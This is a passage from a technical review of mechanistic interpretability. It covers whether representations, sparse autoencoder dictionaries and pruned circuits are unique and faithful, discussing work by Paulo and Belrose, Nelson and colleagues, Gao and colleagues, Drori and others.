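| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.705 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.815 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.706 |

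The ICA rotation gave the best score for all six genes, although it improved on rescaling alone by only 0.004 to 0.025. The random rotation is a control. A rotation keeps all the information in the representation, so the differences between the last two columns come from the direction of the axes. Decision trees split the data on one coordinate at a time, so they work better when a single coordinate carries the relevant signal. ICA also concentrated more of the information about altered genes in the most important quarter of the coordinates.

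This is good evidence that ICA finds useful axes in a large model, but weaker evidence that these axes are the true biological and technical variables, because nobody knows what those variables are. The experiment also analysed only one trained model, so it does not show that retraining would produce the same axes.

### Choices in training

According to these results, a developer who wants repeatable representations should keep the later layers close to distance-preserving. Orthogonal layers enforce this most directly. Nelson and colleagues also cite evidence that several common techniques have a similar effect, including weight decay and residual connections, in which a layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. It is unclear how close these techniques bring a real model to preserving distances. If a small change in the activations always changes the output by between 0.9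 and 1.1 times as much, the distortion factor can reach 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. This corresponds to L = 0.22, more than a hundred times the value at which the bound for three activations becomes uninformative.

More data and wider layers also seem to help, and the model needs more possible outputs than it has activations in its final layer. Applying ICA after training does not reduce the model's capabilities, because it leaves the model unchanged. Fitting ICA for the microscopy model took about an hour on 128 processor cores.

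A developer should not expect the same choices to make circuits unique, because orthogonalization correlated only weakly with the uniqueness of the explanation in the experiments on small Boolean networks.

### Why a fixed representation is not an explanation

A representation shows what a layer has computed for each input, but not how the earlier layers computed it. In the two XOR circuits, for example, h₁ − 2h₂ and k₁ + k₂ both give the correct answers on the four inputs, but at different scales, and a suitable final weight makes them identical. A network with only the h units and a network with only the k units could therefore have the same final representation while using different rules.

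The theorem on intermediate layers does not exclude this case, because the later computation loses information. The h units have the activations (0, 0) on the input (0, 0) and (2, 1) on the input (1, 1), and the next step maps both to 0. The k units have the activations (0, 0) on both inputs. No rigid motion can relate the two hidden layers, since only the h units separate the two inputs. Many useful computations discard information in this way, such as when a model gives two different sentences the same answer, and the outputs constrain the layers before such steps least.

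Networks with identical hidden activations can still have different mechanisms. If units a and b always agree, three rectangle networks that share these activations but have outgoing weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) give the same outputs on every picture. But if an analyst forces a to 0 on a picture of a rectangle, the network with weights (2, 0) outputs "no" and the other two still output "yes". The outputs could distinguish the three networks if the training data included pictures on which a and b differed. Otherwise, only an intervention or the weights themselves can distinguish them.

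## When a dictionary of features is unique

Even if every training run gave a layer the same activations, an analyst would still have to divide them into features. Independent component analysis finds at most one direction per activation, but many researchers think language models represent far more features than a layer has activations. They call this superposition.

Superposition works if few features are active on any one input. A layer with two activations can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the projections onto the other two directions are both −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0, so a later layer reads all three features correctly. If the first two are both active with strength 1, they interfere, and each reading drops to 0.5.

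A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate these features again. Given an activation vector x from a finished model, it computes

z = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b,

where σ sets most entries of z to zero. The columns of D are vectors of length 1 called atoms, and together they form the dictionary. The list z is the code for x, and its entries are often called latents. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² and keeps the codes sparse. An L1 SAE adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in z, while a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries. A small SAE might have 4,096 atoms for 768 activations and use 40 atoms per input.

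### Conditions for a unique code

Take three atoms in the plane: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2. The vector (3, 0) equals 3d₁, and no other single atom can produce it. Since no two atoms are parallel, every code that uses one atom is unique. The vector (2, 1) requires two atoms, and any two will do:

| Atoms | Code for (2, 1) | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ and d₂ | 2d₁ + d₂ | 3 |
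| d₁ and d₃ | d₁ + √2d₃ | 2.41 |
| d₂ and d₃ | −d₂ + 2√2d₃ | 3.83 |

All three codes reconstruct the vector perfectly. Requiring positive entries excludes the code with d₂ and d₃, and an L1 penalty selects the one with d₁ and d₃. If the network built the vector from d₁ and d₂, the penalty would select the same wrong code every time.

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. Here it is 3, because any two atoms are independent but d₁ + d₂ − √2d₃ = 0. If the spark is greater than 2m, every code with at most m atoms is unique. Suppose two different codes z and z′ with at most m atoms each satisfy Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2m nonzero entries, so some set of at most 2m atoms is dependent. This contradicts the assumption that the spark is greater than 2m. The three atoms satisfy that assumption for m = 1, since 3 > 2, but not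 for m = 2.

Checking the spark of a realistic dictionary is infeasible. For codes with 40 active atoms out of 4,096, every set of 80 atoms would have to be linearly independent, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ such sets. Mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, is much easier to compute. Codes with m active atoms are unique if μ(2m − 1) < 1, because atoms that overlap so little cannot cancel one another. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition as μ(m − 1) < 1, but the three atoms are a counterexample. Their coherence is 0.71, so they meet that condition for m = 2, yet (2, 1) has three two-atom codes.

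The correct condition is too strict for most SAEs. A bound that Lloyd Welch proved in 1974 implies that among 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, some pair has an absolute cosine of at least 0.033. The condition therefore fails for codes with more than 15 atoms, no matter how the dictionary is trained. Codes with 40 atoms may still be unique, because low coherence is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

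The restricted isometry property is less strict and also covers imperfect reconstruction. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. Suppose this holds with δ < 1 for all z with up to 2m nonzero entries, and two codes with m atoms each reconstruct x to within ε. Then D(z − z′) has length at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, that is about 0.28.

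These conditions all apply to a known dictionary, and learning the dictionary also requires suitable data. If every data point uses only one of the three atoms, the points lie on three lines, which determine the atoms up to order and sign. If each point uses two atoms and the points fill the plane, any two non-parallel directions can reconstruct them all, so the data do not determine the dictionary.

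### SAEs trained from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

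When an SAE with 131,000 latents was trained more than once on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. An MLP block is the part of a transformer layer that contains ordinary hidden units. For an SAE with about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

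Some of these unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its best match in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Failing to find a feature with one SAE is therefore little evidence that the model lacks it.

Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This may be because an L1 penalty breaks ties that TopK does not, as in the codes for (2, 1). If so, the greater stability would not show that L1 features are closer to the ones the model uses.

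Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the many local optima of the training loss. Statistical identifiability concerns only runs that reach the lowest loss, so their results do not prove that the best dictionary is ambiguous. But an analyst has to work with the dictionaries that training finds. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds and presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

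### More stable dictionaries

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched atoms from TopK SAEs on language-model activations. They argue that high consistency is achievable with a good choice of architecture. Features that matched well also tended to have similar explanations.

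This result conflicts less with the 30% figure than it seems to. The average cosine can be 0.80 even if almost two thirds of the pairs are below 0.7. The average also excludes the encoder vectors. Differences in dictionary size and training recipe probably explain some of the remaining gap.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each dictionary atom to be a weighted average of 32,000 cluster centres of the activations, apart from a small correction. On DINOv2, an image model from Meta, this gave dictionaries from different seeds an average matched cosine of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK dictionaries and 0.71 for L1 dictionaries. Reconstruction was almost unchanged, with 89.3% of the variance explained instead of 89.5%.

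Part of that gain may come from how the dictionaries are initialised. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at a cluster centre, so runs that share the same centres begin with the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from the same random seed, so that features matched across layers more easily.

The archetypal dictionary is also less suited to unique codes. Its coherence was 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the TopK dictionary, so at least two of its atoms are only about 13 degrees apart. Swapping one for the other changes the reconstruction very little. A constraint that makes a dictionary more repeatable can therefore also make its codes more ambiguous.

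There is some evidence that the archetypal features are also closer to the true ones. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, fed them to image models and checked whether single latents indicated which objects were present. For DINOv2, accuracy was 94% with the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% with TopK. Always answering "absent" would give an accuracy of 56% to 80%, depending on the number of possible objects, so the TopK result is close to the top of the range for guessing.

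### Putting features in order

Wang and colleagues propose fixing the order of the atoms as well. In each training step, their ordered SAE reconstructs the activations from only the first ℓ atoms, with ℓ chosen at random. The atoms at the front are available most often, so useful atoms move there. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do the same with a few fixed group sizes but do not fix the order within each group.

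The accompanying theorem states that training recovers the true atoms exactly, ordered by how often they occur in the data, if the spark is above 2m and all codes are nonnegative. But the theorem needs a further assumption about strengths, because the loss also depends on how strongly each atom is active. Suppose two perpendicular atoms never occur together, one with strength 1 in half of the data and the other with strength 10 in a tenth of the data. Leaving out the common atom adds 0.5 to the average squared error, and leaving out the rare one adds 10, so minimizing the loss puts the rare atom first.

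The theorem assumes that the dictionary is already unique except for the order of its atoms, which is a harmless ambiguity. Ordering might still help training find a good solution. On synthetic data with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, the average cosine between learned and true atoms was 0.81 for ordered SAEs and 0.48 for ordinary ones. On Google's Gemma-2 2B, however, ordered SAEs were less stable on average than Matryoshka SAEs. Only their leading features, roughly the first 1,000 to 2,000 of 4,096, were more stable.

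### Why a stable dictionary can have unstable codes

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, require two training runs to agree on both the dictionary and the codes, up to the order and signs of the atoms. They prove that two runs can agree on the dictionary but still have different codes. They construct a dictionary in which two different pairs of atoms span the same plane. One encoder can use the first pair for every vector in that plane while another uses the second, and both produce the same reconstructions.

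The three-atom dictionary has the same problem. Suppose d₂ stands for "medical topic" and d₃ for "formal tone". One SAE might code (2, 1) with d₁ and d₂, and another with d₁ and d₃. An auditor would then find a different concept in each SAE's code for the same text, even though both SAEs learned the same atoms.

Nelson and colleagues identify three obstacles to unique codes and propose a change for each.

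**One-sided features.** Ordinary SAEs allow only positive entries in the code, so the dictionary often needs both an atom d and its near-opposite −d. This wastes atoms and pushes the coherence towards 1. Signed TopK instead keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values. For the scores 3, −5 and 1 with k = 1, ordinary TopK keeps 3 and signed TopK keeps −5.

**Overlapping atoms.** The restricted isometry property covers every combination of atoms, including those that never occur. The approximate version covers only the atoms active on either of two inputs drawn from the data. To encourage the approximate version, training penalizes the average of (λ − 1)², where the λ are the eigenvalues of DₛᵀDₛ and Dₛ contains a chosen set of atoms. The penalty equals the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the others in the set, averaged over all atoms in the set. It is 0 for d₁ and d₂, which are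 perpendicular, and 0.5 for d₁ and d₃. When 40 atoms are active on each input, training applies the penalty to the 80 atoms that score highest on that input.

**Weak encoders.** An ordinary encoder scores all atoms in a single step, and overlapping atoms interfere with one another's scores. If it scores each atom by its dot product with (2, 1), the scores are 2 for d₁, 1 for d₂ and 2.12 for d₃, so it selects d₁ and d₃ even if the true code uses d₁ and d₂. The proposed encoder takes five steps and adjusts the scores at each step based on the atoms it selected earlier.

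By the main theorem, two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if both reconstruct nearly all inputs to within a small error, both satisfy the approximate isometry condition, and their active atoms vary enough. For example, no two atoms can always occur together, much as sparse shift autoencoders cannot separate concepts that always change together. The remaining differences go to zero as the reconstruction error does. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalized the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, with help from GPT-6 Astra. They found that one assumption, about the variety of the codes, was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

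A small isometry penalty does not guarantee uniqueness, because the theorem depends on the worst eigenvalue, while the penalty averages over all of them. If one of 80 eigenvalues were zero, some codes would be exactly ambiguous, but that eigenvalue would add only about 0.0125 to the penalty. For comparison, 80 random directions in 768 dimensions have a penalty of about 0.10.

### Measured gains in stability and reconstruction

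On synthetic data with 4,096 known atoms, the changes together raised the overlap between the active atoms of two runs from 0.11 to 0.997 and reduced the reconstruction error from 0.447 to 0.001. The overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The comparison favours signed TopK somewhat, because the synthetic codes contained negative entries, which an ordinary TopK SAE cannot represent with a single atom.

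Results on real activations were mixed. In the table, each SAE includes the changes in the rows above it for the same model. The difference between codes is relative to their average length.

| Model | SAE | Reconstruction error | Cosine between dictionaries | Overlap of active atoms | Difference between codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| | Signed TopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
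| | With isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| | With five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 |
| | Signed TopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 |
| | With isometry penalty | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.372 |
| | With five-step encoder | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.451 |

Signed TopK made the largest difference on Pythia. Two runs that each used 40 atoms per input had about 31 in common, up from about 23, while the reconstruction error rose by 7%. Adding the isometry penalty then reduced the overlap on Pythia but increased it on DINOv2. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction on both models but the lowest overlap.

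No variant improved both reconstruction and overlap on real activations. When agreement between runs is measured by the difference between their codes instead of by overlap, the five-step encoder improved on TopK in both reconstruction and agreement on Pythia, but not on DINOv2. A smaller difference with less overlap suggests that the two runs agreed on the strongest atoms and disagreed on weaker ones. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the main remaining obstacle, and Paulo and Belrose suspect the same for ordinary SAEs.

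The changes add little training time: training the full version on Pythia took about five hours instead of four. A related regularizer, *C²R* (2026), penalizes atoms that point in similar directions and are active together. It preserves reconstruction quality and reduces two common faults, in which several latents split one feature or a specific latent suppresses a more general one.

### How sparsity can favour the wrong mechanism

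An SAE describes what a layer represents. Researchers use transcoders to describe how the layer computes it. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output through a sparse code. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers trace circuits through the transcoder's features instead of the model's units.

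A network can compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps, with the first layer computing both XORs and the second computing their AND. When both XORs are true, a faithful description has three active features, two in the first layer and one in the second. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single first-layer feature that is active only for one combination of inputs, such as a and c true with b and d false, and that writes both the intermediate values and the final answer. Four such features cover every input for which the answer is true.

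The rewritten account gives the right outputs with fewer active features, so it scores better on the sparsity objective. Writing to additional layers can also add little to the penalty. If the penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined together, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a penalty of √4 = 2, while four separate features, one per layer, would have a total penalty of 4.

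*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this failure in a Boolean toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoders represented multi-step circuits as sums of single-step ones. An auditor who trusted this account would conclude that the second layer does nothing, but the real network can't compute the answer without it. The evidence for real language models is preliminary. Cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, but the true circuits are unknown.

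The problem can occur without connections across layers. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained single-layer transcoders to imitate a network that outputs the absolute value of each input. When one data point, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature for that point. The original network treats the point like any other, but a special feature lets the transcoder handle it with one active latent instead of three.

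The two mechanisms respond differently to small changes in the input. At the repeated point, raising the first input by 0.1 changes only the first output of the real network, but it changes the first three outputs when the memorized feature is used. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the transcoder's and the network's Jacobians, which record how each output responds to each input. This removed the memorized feature in the toy model. He describes the work as very preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition blurs their Jacobians.

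### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

The output of an MLP block is a weighted sum of fixed vectors. Each hidden unit, or neuron, contributes its activation times its outgoing weights. The activations therefore form a code that requires no further training, so it does not change with an SAE's random seed. Researchers have mostly avoided using this code because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

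In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived, then did the same with the circuit itself. With a circuit of about 200 neurons, nearly all of the preference survived the first test and almost none survived the second, which matched the results for SAE circuits.

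Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP block, which adds the neurons' contributions together and has no natural axes. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons are natural axes for the computation because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features until Arora and colleagues replaced the usual method of estimating each unit's importance with a better one called RelP. How sparse a circuit looks therefore depends partly on the method used to find it.

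They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. Suppressing the neurons associated with Texas made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron's activation made the model's top answer the state instead of its capital.

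Using neurons avoids the reconstruction error and unstable dictionaries of SAEs, but a small circuit of neurons need not be unique. Disabling the circuit can reveal a separate one that does the same task. In the four-unit XOR network, disabling h₁ and h₂ leaves k₁ and k₂, which still give every correct answer, so the h circuit would fail this test. The test can miss an alternative circuit that shares neurons with the first, however, and the agreement task is simple. The labels on groups of neurons are also approximate. One neuron in the group for Dallas responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" responds to words ending in "un".

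### Training the model itself to meet the conditions

The stability experiments changed the SAE but not the language model. In principle, a developer could also train the language model so that its activations have a unique sparse code. The conditions for uniqueness allow superposition, provided that few features are active at once and features that occur together point in sufficiently different directions.

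A developer can enforce sparse activations by keeping only the strongest neurons in each block. Some current architectures, such as mixture-of-experts models, already move in this direction by passing each input through only a few of many MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues suggest that such designs may help explain why neurons are a sparse basis. A developer could also apply the isometry penalty to the outgoing weights of neurons that are active together. The penalty barely affected reconstruction in the SAEs, but that is weak evidence about how much it would reduce the performance of a language model, which has to predict text under the same constraint.

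The activations between layers would be harder to decompose uniquely, because they sum contributions from many blocks. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks of 14,336 neurons, so about 459,000 neurons write to the same 4,096 dimensions. By Welch's bound, the coherence condition could guarantee unique codes for at most 32 active neurons across the whole model. The approximate isometry condition might allow more, since it covers only combinations of active neurons that occur, but a developer would have to test it on the kind of text the model will process in use.

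Uniqueness also depends on what the model has to represent, because some features may form a continuous curve instead of separate directions. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and a dictionary covers the circle with eight evenly spaced atoms. If all times are equally common and each code uses one atom, rotating all eight atoms by ten degrees leaves the average error unchanged, so the choice of atoms is arbitrary.

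A unique code would not guarantee meaningful atoms either. A model's neurons could have perpendicular outgoing weights and still each respond to a mixture of concepts. The code would then identify which neurons were active, but not what they represent or how earlier layers computed their activations. Making the weights sparse addresses the computation more directly, because it limits which units can influence one another.

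## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

A transformer with almost all weights set to zero has far fewer paths that an analyst could mistake for the cause of a behaviour. An L1 penalty did little to make explanations unique in small logic networks, and it can leave many weights small but not zero. Gao and colleagues instead set most of a language model's weights to exactly zero during training.

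### Training with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2 in design and learn to predict Python code. Training repeats three steps:

1. Compute an ordinary update for every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
3. Lower that fraction slightly. It falls steadily over the first half of training and then stays at its target, which is about one nonzero weight in 1,000 for the sparsest models.

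Suppose a matrix has the entries 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and only two can be nonzero. Step 2 keeps 0.9 and −0.5 and sets the others to zero. A zeroed entry can return only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than one of the kept entries. Connections removed early may never come back, which may be why a gradual schedule helped, so which connections remain may also depend on the random starting weights.

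Gao and colleagues also set three quarters of the activations to zero at each point in the network. This mild sparsity helped, but stronger activation sparsity gave worse models at the same level of interpretability. They kept one part of the model dense, a table that predicts the next token from the current token alone. Without it, the model would have to use some of its few connections to store which tokens often follow each other. Keeping only the largest weights gave slightly lower loss at every level of sparsity than a smoother penalty on the number of nonzero weights.

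### Pruning a model down to a circuit

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for the small part that performs a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in Python code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

A circuit in this work consists of nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one coordinate inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the vector passed between layers. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

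The pruning method learns a mask, which has one adjustable number for each node. A node stays in the circuit if its number is positive. Otherwise its activation is frozen at its average over the general training data, a procedure called mean ablation. If a neuron's average is 0.2, for instance, it outputs 0.2 on every token of every prompt. Training the mask minimizes

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

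where c sets the price of a node. The model's own weights don't change. Because the choice between keeping and removing a node is a sudden step with no useful slope, the method substitutes the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve when it adjusts the mask.

A final search finds the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token. Finding good pruning settings took 256 runs for each combination of model and task. The method also rescales and shifts the pruned model's output scores to improve their calibration, but Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this is justified.

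Circuits in the sparse models had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in dense models with comparable loss on general code. Gao and colleagues also tried the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact, and performance on the task collapsed. The circuits were therefore sufficient and necessary for the tasks, at least under mean ablation.

### A circuit for closing strings

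The complete circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses attention, in which a head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and copies values mostly from the tokens whose keys match best.

In an early layer of the model, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The head therefore finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

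The query in this head appears to be constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value for all general code, the loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good approximation, but not exact. The two neurons, the key and the value have 41 edges to the rest of the model, of which this circuit uses nine. Because there are so few edges, an analyst might be able to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. That would be a much stronger result than finding it with a search that optimizes for task performance.

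### A circuit for counting brackets, and the failure it predicted

Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that works in three steps:

1. It detects each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far, and the result serves as a measure of nesting depth.
3. A later head checks whether that average is above a threshold, and if so the model predicts two closing brackets.

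Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. If the threshold is 0.15, the circuit can separate a flat list from a nested one after ten tokens, when one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. After 20 tokens, two brackets give only 0.1, so the circuit classifies the nested list as flat. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment causes the opposite mistake by raising the average for a flat list.

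The unpruned model made both mistakes. It failed on long nested lists, and a comment with extra brackets made it close a flat list twice. This is good evidence for the explanation, because nobody had used these inputs to find the circuit, and a model that kept an exact count would have answered correctly. Dense models of similar capability also made such errors, so they may compute an average too, although the errors alone don't establish that.

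The published diagram shows seven nodes and four edges after some manual simplification. It omits 11 attention coordinates and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges to the rest of the model. It also omits a later attention layer that contains what Gao and colleagues call essentially the same circuit. They removed this layer and scaled up the earlier one to compensate. Replacing the later layer's contribution with a multiple of the earlier one's raised the loss on general code by 0.0007, while removing it raised the loss by 0.004, so most of the contribution was redundant. The model had learned a duplicate circuit despite having very few connections, and this kind of duplication produces rival circuits.

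### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models would be more useful if their circuits also explained ordinary dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model and connected the two at each layer with a bridge, which is a pair of small maps. One map turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse.

The bridges are trained to predict each network's activations from the other's. Training also runs hybrid models that start in one network and switch to the other through a bridge, and it penalizes any difference between their predictions and the dense model's. Ideally, training would cover every combination of sparse and dense layers, but the number of combinations doubles with each layer, so each hybrid switches only once.

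To test the result, the researchers changed one coordinate in the sparse model and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. In a prompt with a double quotation mark, they set the coordinate for the type of mark to its value for a single quotation mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit made the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" more like one beginning with "while", but the effect was weaker.

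These edits show that a direction in the dense model carries the relevant information, but not that the dense model computes it with the sparse model's circuit, since two networks can share a representation and compute it differently. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### What the sparsity costs

Fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but a higher loss on general code. Making the model larger by adding units, with the number of nonzero weights held fixed, lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller, because training had more places to put each connection and each unit had fewer connections. More training data also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

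Circuits were 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with the same loss. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more compute to match a dense one, for reasons Gao and colleagues explain in an appendix, so a dense model trained with equal compute would predict much better.

Modern AI chips get most of their speed from hardware that multiplies dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, this hardware performs about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. In the sparsest models, only about 33 of the 32,768 weights in a 128 by 256 block are nonzero. The chip can either multiply the whole block, including all the zeros, or use its slower, more flexible units, which are the better choice when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. Current chips support one regular pattern of zeros, two in every group of four weights, but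 it can at most double the speed.

Training is also inefficient in other ways. Working out which weights to change requires multiplying two dense matrices, even though most of the resulting changes have no effect. The optimizer, which turns gradients into updates, stores running statistics for every weight, including the zeros. The first half of training also uses many more connections than the finished model has.

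Better software could reduce some of this inefficiency. But Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips could not make scattered connections as efficient as dense ones, because the wiring needed to send any weight anywhere takes up space. They think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights needs matrices with 10 billion entries in total. The researchers hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and use them to study circuits that larger models may share. Another option is to train a sparse model with bridges on a narrow but important topic, such as deception or refusal.

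### Whether a pruned circuit is what the model runs

A small circuit that performs a task may still be unfaithful to the model. Gao and colleagues discuss a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Under this test, swapping two activations of a node that the explanation treats as equivalent should not matter, and neither should replacing the activation of a supposedly irrelevant node with its value on a random text. Their circuits don't fully pass. In early experiments, random replacement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which removes all variation from the irrelevant nodes.

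In February 2026, Jacob Drori replicated the main result on models trained on simple children's stories, then examined how faithful the circuits were. On two of three language tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only some sparse models did. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the advantage does not come only from sparse models having fewer edges.

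The pruning method could also find circuits for behaviour that the model did not have. In the ordinary pronoun task, the model is given a name and predicts "he" or "she". Drori made a nonsense version where the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit that gave the nonsense answers a typical probability above 95%, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

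This is possible because the mask can choose from so many circuits. A model with 10,000 nodes, for example, has nearly 10⁸⁸ sets of 30. For almost any simple behaviour, some of these sets will produce it once everything else is frozen. The nonsense circuit is larger, which is mildly reassuring, but an analyst who knew only that a 30-node circuit performed well could not conclude that the model used it.

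Some circuits for real tasks were unfaithful too. One attention head focused on the name in the full model, but in the pruned circuit it had no queries or keys left and spread its attention evenly. It still worked because the remaining values were large only at names. In other cases, a node changed its meaning. For example, one node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit.

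### Different seeds, different predictions

Drori's experiment most relevant to uniqueness used prompts with two people, such as "when Mia fell, Leo helped", which the model should complete with "her". All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female, so two rules give the correct answer: use the pronoun for the person named first, or use the opposite of the pronoun for the person named second. If both people are female, the rules disagree, and only the first rule is right.

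Drori pruned the same sparse model 100 times with different random masks and data orders, and the circuit reached the target loss in 77 runs. On new prompts with two people of the same gender, many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero, as the wrong rule would. The full model averaged 81% on those prompts, so it can't have relied on the wrong rule alone.

An auditor who ran the search once might have found either kind of circuit. Both met the criterion for a good explanation, but they predicted opposite behaviour on inputs outside the test. Training most weights to zero did not remove this ambiguity.

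The model's normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, may cause part of the problem. Removing nodes makes the remaining activations smaller, and the next normalization layer then amplifies them, so a few nodes can have a much larger effect in the circuit than in the full model. Drori prevented this by fixing the scale at its value in the full model. The circuits became much larger, and on the new prompts they behaved better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

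These results are evidence against the pruning method more than against sparse training. They may also overstate the faults of the original version, because Drori mostly set removed activations to zero instead of their average. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, though the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes.

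*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size found by several discovery methods, with 30 seeds for each task. The circuit that behaved worse on held-out prompts sometimes had the higher faithfulness score, so choosing the highest-scoring circuit from many runs is not a reliable way to find the right one.

### Removing nodes in every combination

Mean ablation removes all nodes outside the circuit at once. This can hide nodes that matter but whose effects cancel out. A stricter test removes many combinations of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversarial search for the one that does the most damage.

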